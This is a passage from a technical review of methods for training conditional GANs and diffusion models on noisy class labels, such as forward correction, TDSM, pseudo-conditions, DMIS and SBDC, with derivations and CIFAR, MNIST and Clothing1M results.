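Kaneko and colleagues also repaired the AC-GAN. Their version, rAC-GAN, leaves the discriminator alone and corrects the auxiliary classifier. It uses a technique from Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, called forward correction. The classifier outputs a probability q(y | x) for each clean class. Before comparing this output with the observed label, the program passes it through T:

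loss = −log Σ_y q(y | x) T(y, ỹ)

Under 40% symmetric noise, an uncorrected classifier shown an unmistakable picture of a cat minimises its loss by giving "cat" a probability of 60% and each of the other nine classes about 4.4%, since these are the frequencies of the labels. With forward correction, the classifier can give "cat" a probability of 100% and achieve the same loss, because multiplying by T turns its prediction into the same 60% and 4.4%. More generally, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities of the noisy labels equal the true ones, and if T has an inverse, only the correct clean-class probabilities produce them.

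The generator trains against the clean output q, so the most likely class for the label "cat" is cat, even if most of the images labelled "cat" are dogs. This guarantee is weaker than the one for rcGAN because the theorem covers only the classifier, and a generator can satisfy a perfect classifier by repeatedly producing a few easily recognised cats. Kaneko and colleagues cite earlier findings that AC-GANs tend to lose variety in this way, which is partly why they developed rcGAN.

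Forward correction can also overfit. A flexible classifier may memorise the noisy label of each training image, and no correction helps after that. *Label Noise* (2023) starts from the minimum average loss that a classifier can achieve on new data when labels are noisy. With unambiguous images, ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, this minimum is about 1.55, using natural logarithms. A training loss below the minimum is a sign of memorisation, so the paper proposes stopping the loss from falling any further.

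### Multiplying by the inverse matrix

Patrini and colleagues describe a second technique, backward correction, which changes the loss instead of the prediction. For an example with observed label ỹ, it replaces the loss with a weighted sum of the losses for all possible labels:

corrected loss = Σ_y T⁻¹(ỹ, y) · loss(x, y)

On average over the noise, the backward-corrected loss equals the loss with clean labels for every model, whereas forward correction only guarantees that the best model is the same as with clean labels. Backward correction therefore has the stronger theoretical guarantee, but Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction worked better in practice.

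T⁻¹ causes problems in training because it has large and negative entries. With ten classes and 70% correct labels, the observed label gets a weight of 1.45 and each of the others gets −0.05. With 12.5% correct labels, the weights are 32.5 and −3.5. The weights always add up to 1, and the errors they introduce cancel out over many examples, but each training image usually has only one observed label. A network that recognises individual images can therefore lower its training loss by making the negatively weighted terms as large as possible. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which makes the weights smaller but corrects for only part of the noise.

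Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, replaced these weights with the probability of each clean label given the observed ones, which always lies between 0 and 1. For two equally common classes and a labeller who is right 55% of the time, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, compared with 5.5 and −4.5 under backward correction. This can work well for a classifier, which only has to rank the right class first. But spreading each real image over its possible labels mixes the classes a second time, so a GAN trained this way would learn an even more blended distribution than it would from the noisy labels alone.

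As a baseline, Thekumparampil and colleagues built a GAN with backward correction, which they called the "unbiased GAN". Its discriminator gives each real image a weighted score over all ten labels, while generated images keep their clean labels.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table shows how often a judge recognised the requested digit on MNIST, and the amplification factor from the bound. RCGAN+y is a variant whose discriminator also receives the label at its first layer.

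| Correct labels | Factor | RCGAN | RCGAN+y | Unbiased GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 3.3 | 99.1% | 97.6% | 86.9% |
| 40% | 4.6 | 98.3% | 97.6% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 7.3 | 97.8% | 98.5% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 15.4 | 44.0% | 98.7% | 10.0% |
| 12.5% | 64 | 11.0% | 90.5% | 10.0% |

RCGAN stayed near perfect until only 30% of the labels were correct. The unbiased GAN did equally well with 60% correct labels but collapsed when fewer were correct. Thekumparampil and colleagues attribute the collapse to the large entries of T⁻¹, but with 40% correct labels those entries are only 2.8 and −0.2. Their negative signs probably matter as well as their size.

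The RCGAN+y column shows that this variant kept working at much higher noise levels than RCGAN, even though the proof for projection discriminators does not cover it. Its inventors suspect that a discriminator in which the label enters only at the end is too simple to pick up the faint signal in very noisy labels. RCGAN+y was harder to train when there was little noise, so they had to add artificial noise for the first 30 epochs, leaving only about 30% of the labels correct, and then gradually remove it. The result also shows that recovery is possible even with a factor of 64, where the theoretical guarantee is very weak.

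In a separate comparison, averaged over ten runs, RCGAN scored 99.4% at noise levels of 20%, 30% and 50%, while a standard AmbientGAN scored 94.0%, 90.2% and 85.7%. Both corrupt the generated labels, so the gap comes from the discriminator and how it is trained. Without the projection design, training got worse whenever a small batch of real pairs and a batch of generated pairs happened to have different mixes of labels.

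On CIFAR-10, the judge accepted 75.1% of the images from a GAN trained on clean labels. RCGAN scored 72.4% at 20% noise and 70.0% at 40%, compared with 50.7% and 34.0% for an uncorrected GAN. RCGAN's score fell to 44.3% at 60% noise and to 11.1%, about the level of random guessing, at 80%. The unbiased GAN scored about 40% at 40% noise, and its pictures were visibly broken. Its inception score, an older measure of image quality where higher is better, was about 4, compared with 8.05 for RCGAN.

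A trained generator can also correct the labels in its dataset. For each training image, Thekumparampil and colleagues searched for the random input that made the generator best reproduce the image under each label, then chose the label with the closest match. On 500 MNIST images, with 70% of the labels wrong, the labels recovered through RCGAN were wrong 9.6% of the time. Even with a GAN trained on clean labels, the error rate was 6.9%, so most of the remaining errors came from the search.

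### Missing labels

The same method works for missing labels. Thekumparampil, Oh and Khetan (2019), in *Robust conditional GANs under missing or uncertain labels*, treated "missing" as an eleventh label and erased labels from generated digits at the rate they were missing from the dataset. If a share m of the labels is missing at random, the factor in their bound is (1 + m)/(1 − m), which is 9 when 80% are missing. The generator drew the right digit 98.3% of the time when 10% of MNIST was labelled, but only 16.2% of the time when 5% was. Giving the labelled examples more weight in the loss fixed this, and accuracy then reached 97.1% with only 30 labelled digits in the whole dataset.

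Labels like these are much easier to handle than wrong ones, since any class label that does appear is correct.

### Results across four GAN designs

To test whether correction helps regardless of the underlying GAN, Kaneko and colleagues ran the corrected models through the same CIFAR tests as the uncorrected ones, in all four designs, and supplied the true matrix. The corrected models generally had better class control, except for an rAC-GAN in the WGAN-GP design under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10. Overall image quality was mostly similar with and without correction, but in the two most advanced designs, correction improved it in 32 of 40 comparisons under symmetric noise.

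The recovery is clearest when cats and dogs exchange labels 70% of the time. The judge classified 75.9% of the pictures that rcGAN generated for "cat" as cats and 13.0% as dogs. For rAC-GAN, the figures were 84.8% and 10.3%. The uncorrected conditional GAN generated mostly dogs for the same label. Both corrected models learned the right class from labels that were usually wrong, as the invertibility proof predicts.

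Kaneko's tests also include this exchange at a rate of 50%, where T has no inverse and the proof does not apply. Any success in telling cats from dogs at that rate would have to come from something other than the label statistics.

### Ninety percent noise

Both methods had trouble at a symmetric noise rate of 0.9. Since some of the random replacements are right, 19% of the CIFAR-10 labels are still correct. T therefore has an inverse, with an amplification factor of about 17, and the classes are recoverable in principle. But the generated image receives the requested label so seldom that the generator struggles to connect the two.

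Kaneko and colleagues added a mutual-information term to strengthen the connection between the requested label and the generated image. An extra network learns to predict the label from the image, and the generator's loss falls when the prediction is right. This network trains only on generated images and the clean labels that produced them, so label noise does not affect it. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the judge assigned to the requested class.

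| Design | rAC-GAN | With extra term | rcGAN | With extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 62.7 | 65.1 | 18.9 | 27.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 27.1 | 77.7 | 58.4 | 65.7 |
| CT-GAN | 77.3 | 78.2 | 31.2 | 38.9 |
| SN-GAN | 59.6 | 63.5 | 22.8 | 48.8 |

The term helped in every design, but the gain ranged from 1 to 51 points. It rewards the generator for making its ten classes distinguishable. Any one-to-one assignment of classes to labels would satisfy it equally well, so the generator still has to learn from the noisy labels which class belongs to which label. Larger batches and moderately higher learning rates also tended to help the corrected models in this setting, but did little for the uncorrected ones.

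Scores varied so much between GAN designs that the choice of GAN mattered as much as the choice of correction. The theory does not explain why rcGAN scored 58.4 in one design and 18.9 in another with the same matrix.

### Real errors in Clothing1M

Clothing1M was a harder test because its labelling errors are real. No one knows its true T, so Kaneko and colleagues approximated it from 25,000 images that had both a clean and a noisy label. They then trained the corrected models only on the images with noisy labels.

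Correction raised the GAN-train score by 2.2 points, to 51.7, for the AC-GAN and by 1.2 points, to 49.8, for the conditional GAN. This closed about a third of the gap to training on the smaller clean set for the AC-GAN, and about a quarter for the conditional GAN. The gains are much smaller than on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because the matrix is imprecise. Another likely reason is that the label errors depend on the image as well as its class. A thin sweater is presumably mistaken for a T-shirt more often than a thick one, and a single matrix cannot express this.

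Correction was more useful when combined with clean labels. Trained on the noisy and clean images together, the corrected models reached 57.0 and 55.0, compared with 52.8 and 51.7 without correction. The corrected models also scored slightly higher than models trained on clean images alone, and their overall image quality was better.

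## How is the same correction made in diffusion models?

Na and colleagues applied forward correction to diffusion models in 2024. In their method, transition-aware weighted denoising score matching (TDSM), the network estimates a score for every clean class. The weighted sum of these estimates is the score for the observed label, and the loss compares that sum with the training image. With 40% symmetric noise, TDSM undid most of the damage to class control on CIFAR-10 but only about a fifth of it on CIFAR-100.

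The GAN correction needs only T, because a program can flip the label of each generated image before the discriminator compares it with the training data. A diffusion model has no discriminator and produces no finished images during training. For each noisy image z, it learns an average, E(x | z, label), so the correction has to combine the averages for the clean labels into the average for an observed label, using weights that depend on z.

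### Why the weights depend on the image

Training adds the same kind of Gaussian noise to every image, whatever its label, so the mixture formula also holds for noisy images:

p(z | ỹ) = Σ_y S(ỹ, y) · p(z | y)

Since the gradient of log p is ∇p / p, the score of this mixture is

∇ log p(z | ỹ) = Σ_y S(ỹ, y) · ∇p(z | y) / p(z | ỹ)

Replacing ∇p(z | y) with p(z | y) · ∇ log p(z | y) gives the first theorem of Na and colleagues:

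∇ log p(z | ỹ) = Σ_y w(y) · ∇ log p(z | y), where w(y) = S(ỹ, y) · p(z | y) / p(z | ỹ)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight w(y) equals P(y | ỹ, z), the probability of clean class y given the observed label and the noisy image. Even under class-conditional noise, the correction needs different weights for each image and each noise level.

The same weights apply to the averages, so E(x | z, ỹ) = Σ_y w(y) · E(x | z, y). If z might be a blurred cat or a blurred dog, the best estimate of the original is an average of the cat estimate and the dog estimate, weighted by the probability of each.

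The derivation works for any kind of label that depends only on the true class. *DELTA* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies it to missing labels and to labels that list several candidate classes.

### The two-Gaussian example

Na and colleagues illustrate the weights with two equally common classes of points in a plane. Class 1 has its centre at (3, 3) and class 2 at (−3, −3), both with a variance of 1 in each direction. Each observed label is right 80% of the time. Noise with standard deviation σ raises the variance to 1 + σ². For a point z = (z₁, z₂) labelled 1, the weight of class 1 is then

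w(1) = 1 / (1 + ¼ · exp(−6(z₁ + z₂) / (1 + σ²)))

The table gives this weight at two points, both labelled 1.

| Noise σ | At the centre of class 1 | At the centre of class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Without noise, a point's position determines its class, so a point at (−3, −3) labelled 1 is almost certainly mislabelled. At σ = 30 the two classes overlap almost completely, so the position carries little information about the class, and the weights return to the 0.8 and 0.2 that the label alone implies.

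This also shows that an uncorrected model goes wrong mainly at high noise, so most of the correction has to happen there. At low noise, the model's score completes whatever class the image already shows. At high noise, where sampling starts, the image has no class yet, and when class 1 is requested, the model follows a score that is about one-fifth class 2.

### The corrected loss

Let s(z, y) be the network's estimate of the score for class y. The TDSM loss, averaged over images and noise levels, is

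‖ Σ_y w(y) · s(z, y) − (αx − z)/σ² ‖²

The second term is the usual training target and does not involve the label. Ordinary training compares it with s(z, ỹ) alone.

At the minimum, the weighted sum equals the noisy-label score for every observed label. For a fixed z, put the weights in a matrix W with one row per observed label. The network's scores s\* and the true clean-label scores then satisfy

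W s\* = W s_clean

W is the reverse matrix S with each row divided by p(z | ỹ) and each column multiplied by p(z | y). Gaussian noise makes all of these densities positive, so W is invertible whenever S is, and then s\* = s_clean. This guarantee requires the same assumptions as the one for GANs.

W can still come very close to having no inverse. When little noise has been added to a picture of a cat, it is clearly a cat whatever its label, so the rows of W are nearly identical and the data barely constrain the "dog" score at that picture. This probably does little harm, because clean labels would not constrain that score much either, and a sampler generating a dog seldom comes near the picture.

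### Constant weights

A simpler loss would use the constants S(ỹ, y) as weights. Na and colleagues prove that it has the wrong optimum. Its solution satisfies S s\* = W s_clean, so

s\* = S⁻¹ W s_clean

which in general differs from the clean scores when W differs from S. In the two-Gaussian example, suppose the user asks for class 2 and the current point is (3, 3), the centre of class 1. A correct model would use only the score of class 2. The table shows how much of the score each model takes from class 1 instead.

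| Noise σ | Uncorrected | Constant weights | Posterior weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 26% | 7% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 0% |

Constant weights are nearly right at high noise, where the class is still undetermined. They fail at lower noise, but the points where they fail are ones that a sample of class 2 would rarely reach.

This may be why constant weights did so well in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, they reached a CW-FID of 16.26, compared with 15.92 for posterior weights and 30.45 without correction. Their GAN-train score was slightly higher than that of posterior weights (63.5 compared with 62.3), but their overall FID was worse (3.20 compared with 2.43). Na and colleagues suspect that the model with constant weights leaves out some kinds of image. It scored best on density, which measures how closely generated images cluster around real ones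 and does not fall when whole kinds are missing.

### Estimating the weights

To estimate the posterior weights, Na and colleagues first train a classifier on noisy images at all noise levels. It receives z and the noise level and predicts the observed label. The reverse matrix then converts these predictions into probabilities for the clean classes:

P(y | z) / π(y) = Σᵢ S⁻¹(y, i) · P(ỹ = i | z) / P(ỹ = i)

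Combining the result with the observed label gives the weight:

w(y) = T(y, ỹ) · P(y | z) / P(ỹ | z)

In the two-class example, suppose the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.74 for some z. Since 0.74 = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, z belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9. If its observed label is 1, the weight of class 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.74, or 97%. If its observed label is 2, the weight of class 1 is still 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.26, or 69%, because the image is stronger evidence than the label.

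The inverse matrix can again cause problems. If the classifier gave label 1 a probability of 0.95, the formula would return an impossible clean-class probability of 1.25. Na and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the classifier's output by the transition matrix, which keeps the predicted label probabilities within the range the noise allows, here 0.2 to 0.8.

The classifier can also memorise wrong labels. With longer training, it became better at predicting the observed labels and worse at identifying the clean ones. TDSM's CW-FID worsened from 14.06 with a classifier trained for 100 epochs to 15.92 with one trained for 4,000, while its overall FID improved from 2.55 to 2.43.

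The comparison with constant weights used the 4,000-epoch classifier, so it probably understates the value of posterior weights. Constant weights were 2.2 CW-FID points worse than posterior weights from the shorter-trained classifier, but only 0.3 points worse than those from the 4,000-epoch classifier.

### The training algorithm and its cost

Once the classifier and the matrix are ready, each training step goes as follows:

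1. A program draws an image x with its observed label ỹ, picks a noise level and makes the noisy image z.
2. It computes the posterior weight of every class.
3. The score network runs once for the observed label and once for each other class whose weight exceeds 0.01.
4. The program multiplies each output by its weight, adds the results and compares the sum with the usual target.
5. The network updates only through its output for the observed label. The other outputs count as constants.

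Without the cutoff in step 3, every CIFAR-100 image would need 100 network evaluations. In the CIFAR experiments, an average of only 1.3 weights per image exceeded 0.01. At 40% symmetric noise, the training time per thousand images rose from 1.77 to 2.43 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 1.78 to 3.06 seconds on CIFAR-100. Training the classifier takes additional time, but sampling takes no longer than before because the finished network accepts a clean label directly.

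Step 5 saves memory, but at low noise it makes training nearly ignore mislabelled images. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", the weight on "cat" is close to zero, so the picture produces almost no update. The full loss would instead use it to improve the "dog" output.

The shortcut also relies on Na and colleagues' assumption that labels are usually right. If cat and dog labels are swapped 70% of the time, the "cat" output has a weight of only 0.3 at high noise for an image labelled "cat". If the updates ignore the 0.7 on "dog", an error in the difference between the two scores grows with each step. The corrected GANs recovered the right classes from this kind of noise, and the full TDSM loss should too, but the shortcut probably would not.

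### Results on CIFAR

The table compares uncorrected training with TDSM given the true matrix. Noisy labels raise CW-FID above its clean-label value, and "Damage undone" is the share of that increase that TDSM removed. With clean labels, CW-FID was 10.23 on CIFAR-10 and 66.97 on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and noise | CW-FID, uncorrected | CW-FID, TDSM | Damage undone | FID, uncorrected | FID, TDSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
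| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 16.21 | 12.16 | 68% | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 30.45 | 15.92 | 72% | 2.07 | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 20% | 11.97 | 10.89 | 62% | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 15.18 | 12.54 | 53% | 2.23 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 79.91 | 78.71 | 9% | 2.96 | 4.26 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 100.04 | 93.24 | 21% | 3.36 | 6.85 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 20% | 75.39 | 69.83 | 66% | 2.76 | 2.64 |
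| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 89.13 | 73.13 | 72% | 2.73 | 2.81 |

TDSM improved class control in every case, but it made the overall FID worse whenever the noise was symmetric, doubling it on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise.

The small number of images per class cannot fully explain TDSM's weak results on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, because TDSM worked well on the same dataset with asymmetric noise. Having more classes does not make symmetric noise harder to invert either. At 40% symmetric noise, the amplification factor from the GAN bound is about 2.3 for a hundred classes and 2.4 for ten.

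The cutoff of 0.01 may be the cause. On CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric label noise is spread over 99 wrong classes, so each gets a weight of about 0.004 at high diffusion noise. The program therefore skips them all and keeps only the observed label, with a weight of 0.6. The published algorithm does not rescale this weight, so 0.6 times the network's output has to match the whole target. This inflates the output by about two-thirds and removes the correction at the diffusion noise levels where it matters most.

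On CIFAR-10, each wrong class has a weight of 0.044 at the same noise rate, which is above the cutoff. Under asymmetric noise, the single wrong class has a weight of 0.2 or 0.4. These weights fit the explanation, but confirming it would take a run on CIFAR-100 with a lower cutoff. A corrected GAN, which has no cutoff, doubled its GAN-train score in the same setting, from 9.9 to 19.8. TDSM raised the diffusion model's score from 15.4 to 21.2.

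Na and colleagues used an extra step to make their sample pictures, which therefore look better than these results would suggest. At each point in sampling, they doubled the clean-label score and subtracted the noisy-label score, which pushes the image away from the classes that contaminate the label. On CIFAR-10, this improved every measure except overall FID.

### Real labels and slightly wrong matrices

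On Clothing1M, TDSM improved FID from 6.67 to 4.94, but GAN-train rose only from 46.5 to 47.8. The corrected GANs had gained similarly little on this dataset. Na and colleagues attribute the small improvement in class control to their assumption of class-conditional noise.

Slightly overestimating the noise rate did not hurt the results. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, a matrix that assumed 43% gave a CW-FID of 15.76, marginally better than the 15.92 from a matrix that assumed 40%. Na and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the original CIFAR-10 labels are also wrong.

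To test that idea, they also trained TDSM on the original labels as if 5% were wrong. Density improved slightly on all three datasets, as did coverage, which measures how much of the real variety appears among the generated images. But FID got worse on CIFAR-100, and GAN-train fell slightly on all three. More direct evidence is that the 15 MNIST images with the least weight on their own label included some that were mislabeled or ambiguous.

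### Cleaning the labels first

A developer could instead correct the labels and then train as usual. Na and colleagues tried this, correcting the labels with VolMinNet and DISC, two methods for training classifiers on noisy labels. They then trained diffusion models on the corrected labels, with and without TDSM. The table shows CW-FID at 40% noise.

| Dataset and noise | TDSM alone | Cleaned labels, ordinary training | Cleaned labels, TDSM |
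|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric (VolMinNet) | 15.92 | 11.42 | 10.88 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric (VolMinNet) | 12.54 | 10.62 | 10.61 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric (DISC) | 93.24 | 67.52 | 67.33 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric (DISC) | 73.13 | 78.93 | 76.62 |

TDSM lowered CW-FID by 0.01 to 2.3 points in every combination that Na and colleagues tested. They correctly conclude that it complements label cleaning, but under symmetric noise, cleaning produced most of the improvement and TDSM made the overall FID worse in every case.

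Cleaning may have an advantage partly because TDSM has to assess each picture from its noisy version z. At high noise, z contains almost no information about the class, even though the original x is available during training. A cleaning method uses x itself and can apply the result at every noise level. It does worse when it confuses similar classes, which may be why TDSM alone did better on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise.

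### Very noisy labels

Two groups got different results with TDSM at higher noise rates. Na and colleagues found that it lowered CW-FID on CIFAR-10 from 48.94 to 23.36 at 60% symmetric noise, and from 72.51 to 53.57 at 80%. Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, found smaller drops, from 51.69 to 41.56 at 60% and from 79.42 to 78.98 at 80%. On CIFAR-100, they write that TDSM often collapsed during training above 60% noise, and they give no scores for it at 60% or 80%.

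Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models seem to have been weaker overall than Na's. At 80% noise, their uncorrected model had an overall FID of 5.84, compared with 2.22 for Na's. Wrong labels should barely affect this number, so the difference probably comes from the training setup. Chen and colleagues attribute TDSM's failure at high noise to errors in estimating the transition matrix. If they ran TDSM with an estimated matrix, that could explain part of the gap between the two papers' TDSM results, since Na's main experiments used the true matrix.

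Even with the true matrix, little usable label information remains at 80% noise, where the amplification factor is about 15 for ten classes. In Na's runs, TDSM undid 66% of the damage at 60% noise but only 30% at 80%.

The collapse on CIFAR-100 is also consistent with the cutoff problem. At 80% symmetric noise, each wrong class has a weight of about 0.008, so the program still skips all of them at high noise. Only the observed label remains, with a weight of 0.2, so the network would have to produce five times the correct output to match the target.

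Chen and colleagues propose a method that does not use a transition matrix. It had a lower CW-FID than TDSM in almost all of their comparisons. The exception was CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, where TDSM scored 73.13 and their method scored 89.34, no better than uncorrected training.

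## What can be done without a transition matrix?

Researchers have found four main ways to train or repair a diffusion model on noisy labels without a transition matrix: replace the labels during training, infer the true class with the diffusion model itself, steer a finished model away from mislabelled examples, or give the model a reliability score for each label. All four need something in place of the matrix, such as a majority of correct labels or a score that can be used to find the wrong ones. Reliability scores would be the easiest to use in language-model pretraining, because many taggers already produce a score for each passage.

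### Replacing the labels during training

Chen and colleagues give every training image a pseudo-condition, which is a vector that gradually takes the place of the observed label. On CIFAR-10 the procedure goes as follows:

1. Every pseudo-condition starts as a vector of zeros.
2. A small prediction head, attached to the diffusion network's encoder, receives the noisy image and learns to predict the observed label.
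3. The program moves the image's pseudo-condition toward this prediction, using new = α · old + (1 − α) · prediction.
4. The diffusion network trains on the image with its pseudo-condition instead of its observed label.
5. After 25,000 training steps, the program freezes the pseudo-conditions and continues with ordinary training.

This can work because the head learns with a squared-error loss, so its best prediction is the average observed label of similar images. With 40% symmetric noise, every unmistakable cat gets a vector with 0.6 for "cat" and about 0.044 for each other class, even if its label is "dog". The diffusion model can therefore learn all cats as one class without knowing the noise rate. But if 70% of cats carried the label "dog", their vector would be closest to the pure "dog" label, and a user who asked for a dog would probably get a cat.

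If the head were not frozen, it would eventually memorise the observed labels, and the pseudo-conditions would revert to those labels. Chen and colleagues chose the stopping point empirically, which is harder for a developer who has no clean labels to check against.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, pseudo-conditions alone made the model worse, raising CW-FID from 30.45 to 37.09. CW-FID fell to 10.64 when Chen and colleagues added a second technique, reverse-time diffusion of the condition.

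This technique adds random noise to the pseudo-condition on the opposite schedule from the image, so the network receives the exact pseudo-condition when the image is pure noise and a condition of pure noise when the image is clean. If both were noisiest at the same time, the network would have nothing to work from, and training could become unstable. Chen and colleagues think the extra randomness also strengthens the network's tendency to learn clean patterns first. The noise may also prevent the head from copying the condition when the image is clear enough to classify.

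The equations for this step come from swapping the condition and the random noise in the image's diffusion equation. This swap is not a standard time reversal, so the support for the technique is mainly experimental. The experiments did not include noisy conditions without pseudo-conditions, so they don't show whether both parts are necessary.

The table gives CW-FID under symmetric noise. The clean-label values are again 10.23 and 66.97.

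| Noise | CIFAR-10, uncorrected | CIFAR-10, full method | CIFAR-100, uncorrected | CIFAR-100, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.21 | 10.24 | 79.91 | 71.57 |
| 40% | 30.45 | 10.64 | 100.04 | 76.56 |
| 60% | 51.69 | 33.53 | 117.75 | 104.34 |
| 80% | 79.42 | 68.39 | 146.97 | 133.09 |

At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, the method seems to undo almost all of the damage, but some of its other scores are better than those for clean labels. CW-FID was far better, at 6.8, with 20% asymmetric noise, and coverage was 93.8 with 40% symmetric noise, compared with 81.9 for clean labels. A method that repairs labels should at best match clean ones, so part of the advantage probably comes from differences in training or measurement. The uncorrected scores up to 40% noise are also identical to those of Na and colleagues, which suggests the comparison is between runs by different groups.

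Because the method needs no list of classes, Chen and colleagues could also test it on robot control. In the Push-T task, a diffusion model takes a camera image as its condition and generates the movements of a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. They distorted between 20% and 80% of the images. The score is the overlap between block and target, averaged over three training runs.

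| Distorted images | Uncorrected | Images repaired first | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.6 | 77.8 | 80.3 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| 60% | 68.4 | 71.9 | 72.7 |
| 80% | 68.5 | 71.7 | 71.8 |

The middle column shows results when a separate program removes the distortion. Except at 20%, the full method beats these results by less than a point, which is smaller than the reported variation.

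The method stores a vector for each example and updates it whenever the example comes up again in training. A language model trained on each document only once would have no earlier prediction to average. It would need early stopping less, though, because a head can't have memorised the tag of a document it hasn't been trained on. More seriously, a tagger's mistakes may follow simple patterns, which a head would learn along with the classes.

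### Inferring the class with the diffusion model

*Learning Robust Diffusion Models from Imprecise Supervision* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats the true class as a hidden variable. Its framework, DMIS, covers wrong labels, missing labels and partial labels, which are lists of candidate classes that include the true one. The generative loss has the same form as TDSM's, with a posterior weight for every class, but DMIS gets its class probabilities from the diffusion model it is training.

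To classify an image, the program denoises it under each class label and measures how far each result is from the original. A picture of a cat usually comes out better under "cat" than under "truck". If all classes are equally common, the estimate is

P(y | x) ≈ exp(−error(y)) / Σₖ exp(−error(k))

where each error is a weighted average over several noise levels. For a partial label, the program sets the probabilities of the excluded classes to zero and rescales the rest. For a missing label, every class remains a candidate.

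When some labels are wrong, the classifier needs a different training target. Wu and colleagues start with the observed label and shift the target toward the class that a running average of the model already predicts. Suppose there are two classes, and both the current model and the average give a picture a 90% probability of being a cat. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient on the logits moves the prediction toward dog with a strength of 0.9 if the label is "dog", but toward cat with a strength of only 0.1 if the label is "cat". With the shifted target, both strengths are 0.5. If most cats are labelled correctly, the prediction therefore keeps moving toward 100% cat, whereas under the ordinary loss it would stop at the share of correct labels.

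As with pseudo-conditions, this works only if the right label is the most common one. DMIS also assumes class-conditional noise. Wu and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the clean scores when the posterior weights are exact. But exact weights depend on the noise rates, and the proof does not cover errors in the weights the model infers.

The table shows CW-FID on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

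| Labels | CIFAR-10, uncorrected | CIFAR-10, DMIS | ImageNette, uncorrected | ImageNette, DMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% wrong, symmetric | 29.84 | 13.85 | 80.31 | 60.12 |
| 40% wrong, asymmetric | 14.70 | 13.24 | 62.26 | 58.20 |
| Partial, random candidates | 27.18 | 10.65 | 157.76 | 63.58 |
| Partial, similar candidates | 32.44 | 11.56 | 163.45 | 67.92 |
| Only 10% labelled | 11.84 | 11.77 | 49.22 | 44.31 |
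| Only 1% labelled | 16.25 | 16.12 | 71.66 | 70.27 |

DMIS helped most with partial labels and hardly at all with missing labels on CIFAR-10, where the uncorrected model already did well. In the random-candidate test, each wrong class had a 50% chance of being added to an image's list of candidate labels, so an image had 5.5 candidates on average.

The trained model is also a good classifier. At 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it classified 88.6% of test images correctly, compared with 67.2% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels. A generator can also help to clean a dataset. Wu and colleagues generated a new dataset of the same size, and an ordinary classifier trained on it reached 84.8%.

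The classifier needs one network evaluation per class at every noise level it uses. To save time, Wu and colleagues reuse the same noisy image for all classes and choose noise levels near the middle of the training range. The label makes little difference to the result at very low noise, and the result is unreliable at very high noise.

DMIS averages the model's parameters and keeps no record for each example, so it does not need to revisit documents. A language model can also compute the probability of a passage under each tag directly. But this still takes one evaluation per tag, which would be manageable for "good" and "bad" and would take a great deal of compute for the 844 tags of Castillo and colleagues.

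### Steering a finished model

A developer who discovers labelling errors only after training can use score-based discriminator correction (SBDC), which adjusts the model's sampling and leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Guiding Noisy Label Conditional Diffusion Models with Score-based Discriminator Correction*, Nguyen Cong, Tran Bao and Hoang-Thanh (2025) first use a noise detector to split the training set into images whose labels look right and images whose labels look wrong. They then train a small discriminator D(z, ỹ) to estimate the probability that label ỹ is right for the noisy image z.

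By Bayes' rule, the probability of z among correctly labelled images is proportional to p(z | ỹ) · D(z, ỹ). With an ideal discriminator, the exact correction is therefore simple:

∇ log p(z | ỹ, label correct) = ∇ log p(z | ỹ) + ∇ log D(z, ỹ)

SBDC instead adds γ · ∇ log [D / (1 − D)], with γ = 0.9. This term is γ / (1 − D) times the exact one. When half the labels are wrong and z is almost pure noise, D is about 0.5, so SBDC pushes the image 1.8 times as far from the contaminating classes as the exact term would. That may explain why its samples had a higher average density on CIFAR-10 than those of a model trained on clean labels (114.2 compared with 104.4), but a slightly worse overall FID than uncorrected samples (2.39 compared with 2.02).

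Nguyen Cong and colleagues give a theorem that bounds the error of their correction, SBDC, but the bound is larger than the error from making no correction. The case for SBDC therefore depends on its experiments.

The correction works best when applied during only part of sampling. Nguyen Cong and colleagues tracked how often the image's apparent class changed from one step to the next. It changed most often at intermediate noise levels and rarely afterward, whether or not it was correct. They therefore apply the discriminator only while the noise level is between 50 and 1.5. This is roughly steps 3 to 10 of the usual 18-step schedule, which covers most of the early phase except the very beginning.

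These are the CW-FID scores. With clean labels, they were 9.8 on CIFAR-10 and 64.7 on CIFAR-100.

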